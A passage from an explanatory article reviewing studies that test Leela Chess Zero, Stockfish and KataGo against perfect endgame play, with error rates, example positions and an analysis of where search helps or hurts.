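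Without search, the intermediate network made errors in 10% of the four-piece positions. This rate fell to 0.83% with 400 simulations, 0.56% with 800 and 0.39% with 1,600. Even with 1,600 simulations, its error rate was higher than the strong network's rate without search.

Haque also tested a five-piece endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen, using a random 1% of its positions. The strong network's error rate was 1.86% without search, 0.086% at 400 simulations, 0.052% at 800 and 0.028% at 1,600. These rates are far higher than the four-piece averages, but Haque chose this endgame partly because it is difficult, so the extra piece may not be the only reason.

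These results all come from networks from 2021 or earlier. They count every legal position equally, however unlikely it is to come up in a game.

### A stalemate the search overlooked

In this position, White is in check from the rook. The strong network and all three searches chose the wrong move.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . P . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  k . . . . . . .
4  . r K . . . . .
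3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but Leela played 1 Kc3, which only draws. Black answers 1...Rb6. If White promotes with 2 c8=Q, Black plays 2...Rc6+, attacking the king and the new queen. White has to capture the rook to keep the queen, but this leaves Black in stalemate, with no legal move. With White's king on d3, the same trick fails because Black's king can still go to b4.

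The priors were close, at 32% for Kc3 and 28% for each of the winning moves. The value network's error was larger. It rated the position after Kc3 at 0.91 when the correct value is 0, and gave 0.85 after Kd3 and 0.39 after Kd5 when both should be 1. Kc3 kept the highest average value for about 6,000 simulations. Leela switched to a winning move only at around 12,000, though a person who knows the stalemate trick could find one in a few seconds.

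More often, the policy network is wrong and the value network is right. In one queen endgame, the policy network gave a drawing check a slightly higher probability (10.7%) than a winning one (9.7%), but the value network rated the winning check at 0.35 and the drawing one at almost exactly 0. The search corrected the choice after a few simulations.

### Correct moves that the search rejected

Search can also replace a correct first choice with a mistake. In the next position, White is to move and each side has a pawn to promote.

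```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . p .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  K . . . . . . .
2  . . . P . . . .
1  . k . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The winning move is 1 d4. Both pawns advance and become queens on the fifth move, and White then has the first check. One line continues 6 Qd3+ Kc1 7 Qc3+ Kd1 8 Qa1+. Black's king has to leave the bottom row, and White takes the queen behind it on g1. If White plays 1 Kb3 instead, Black promotes first and the game is a draw.

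The policy network gave the correct move, d4, a slightly higher prior than Kb3 (35.6% compared with 34.8%). But the value network rated the position after Kb3 slightly higher, at 0.146 compared with 0.105 for d4, and that difference was enough to change the chosen move to Kb3. If the search considers only these two moves, both ratings stay fixed and the exploration constant C is 1.5, then after 400 simulations d4 would have about 135 and Kb3 about 265. As the bonus from the prior shrinks, the search increasingly follows the value network's estimates.

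In the actual search, the ratings along the winning line stayed close to 0 until the check on a1, 15 half-moves from the start, where they jumped above 0.99. Leela chose Kb3 at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. The search began to reach positions with such high ratings at about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played d4 from about 2,700 onwards.

Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy network was right and all three searches were wrong, 17 of them with one pawn on each side. The search therefore introduced at least a fifth of the 89 errors that remained at 1,600 simulations. But it also corrected tens of thousands of errors, so turning it off would cause far more errors than it prevented.

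The sample of the five-piece endgame contained 27 such positions. In one of them, the search kept the policy network's winning rook move for only 36 simulations. It then switched between drawing king moves until 80,187 simulations, when it settled on a different winning move.

### Which positions remain hard

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. For a drawn one, it is the length of the longest checkmate that a losing move would allow.

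Without search, the error rate was highest at the depths with the fewest positions, even when the win was short. This suggests that the network does badly on kinds of position it has rarely seen. The queen against rook endgame fits this pattern. Only a few percent of its tested positions are draws, and the network erred in 2.0% of those but only 0.15% of the wins. However, the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, and they propose counting those in Leela's training games as future work. Rare positions may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, a draw with a rook against a queen probably depends on an exact tactic more often than a win does.

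With search, most of the remaining errors were at greater depths. In queen against rook, 400 simulations eliminated every error at depths below about 35 half-moves, according to *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues), a talk that Müller gave in 2024. But the thesis reports some errors at shallow depths in two other endgames. Depth also doesn't reliably predict whether an engine will misplay a particular position. The longest win in the five-piece endgame takes 131 half-moves, and Leela chose a correct first move both with and without search.

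The claim that draws are usually easier than wins has less support. For pawn against queen and pawn against rook, the published error rates for wins and draws are inconsistent with the total number of errors. In the other four endgames played without search, wins were harder in two, draws were harder in one, and the two were almost equally hard in the last. Draws were also clearly harder in the five-piece sample.

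The researchers didn't report errors by the number of correct moves, so their results don't show whether positions with only one correct move are the hardest, as one might expect. They could have tested this because they stored every winning and drawing move for each position. The stalemate example shows that an engine can err even when two moves win.

They attribute the search's mistakes to the value network misjudging positions further down the tree. This explanation fits the examples well, but they did not measure the network's accuracy across whole endgames, so it is unclear how many of the errors such misjudgments cause.

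### The comparison with Stockfish

In 2023 the same group, Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. They tested 17 endgames with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of positions for those with five. Without search, Stockfish made errors in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Leela did better in most four-piece endgames, while Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece tests. In the four tests that included search, searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' errors, and Leela still made fewer.

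The comparison is not entirely fair to Stockfish. Stockfish has no policy network, so it does not normally choose moves straight from its network. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered. Haque notes that Stockfish sometimes chooses a weaker move on purpose at lower skill levels. If the 2850 setting works the same way, some of the errors may be deliberate.

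In won positions where White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish erred more often when White was attacking the pawn. The pawn was under attack in 87% of Stockfish's errors but in only 57.5% of the positions the engine played correctly, which works out to error rates of about 0.39% when the pawn was attacked and 0.08% when it was not. People seldom miss the chance to take the last pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king. In most of the other endgames, Stockfish erred less often when a pawn was under attack, as one would expect. Sadmine and colleagues don't explain the exception.

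### Exact endgame tests in Go

Go has no tablebases for full-size boards, but some endgames can be solved exactly. Near the end of a game, the remaining fights may take place in small areas that do not affect one another. A solver can analyse each area separately and then use combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, to find the best order of play. Müller's solver can handle some endgames more than 60 moves long.

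*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White wins each problem by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake by White loses the game. A strong 18-block network chose a correct move in 58% of the problems without search and 74% with 100 simulations. On 126 positions from perfectly played continuations of similar problems, the figures were 94% and 98%.

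The easier positions often had four to ten winning moves, while the original problems had only one or two. This is some evidence that positions with few correct moves are harder. But the easier set also had fewer contested points, so the number of correct moves may not be the main reason.

More search did not reliably help. As the number of simulations increased from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but later switched to a losing one. In another, the only winning move had a prior of 10%, lower than those of three losing moves, and KataGo never settled on it in more than 200,000 simulations. It estimated White's winning chances at 30% to 34%, when the true figure was 100%.

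KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 won positions and won 109. When the solver played White, it won all 120. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often chose a simple capture over a move worth slightly more. They did not test people on the problems, and many amateurs would probably find half-point differences hard too. The errors are therefore good evidence of imperfect play but weaker evidence of a blind spot that people lack.

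### Tests of newer engines

Nobody seems to have repeated the position-by-position tests with a current Leela network. Haque and colleagues also suggested checking whether Leela plays symmetrical endgame positions consistently. Fluri and colleagues later compared its ratings of rotated boards, but with eight pieces.

Matches between copies of Stockfish with and without access to tablebases provide indirect evidence about its endgame errors. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's documentation, reports that six-piece tablebases added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 8, but only 2.7 to version 15. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reports a gain of 1.3 points for version 17.1 over 50,000 games, less than the margin of error. *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, also by Uski, reports a gain of 1.8 ± 1.5 points from seven-piece tablebases held entirely in memory.

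Errors in simple endgames therefore change the result of very few Stockfish games. This doesn't mean that it plays them perfectly, because many games are decided before so few pieces remain, and looking up positions can take time away from the search. The results are also weak evidence about Leela, whose search works differently.
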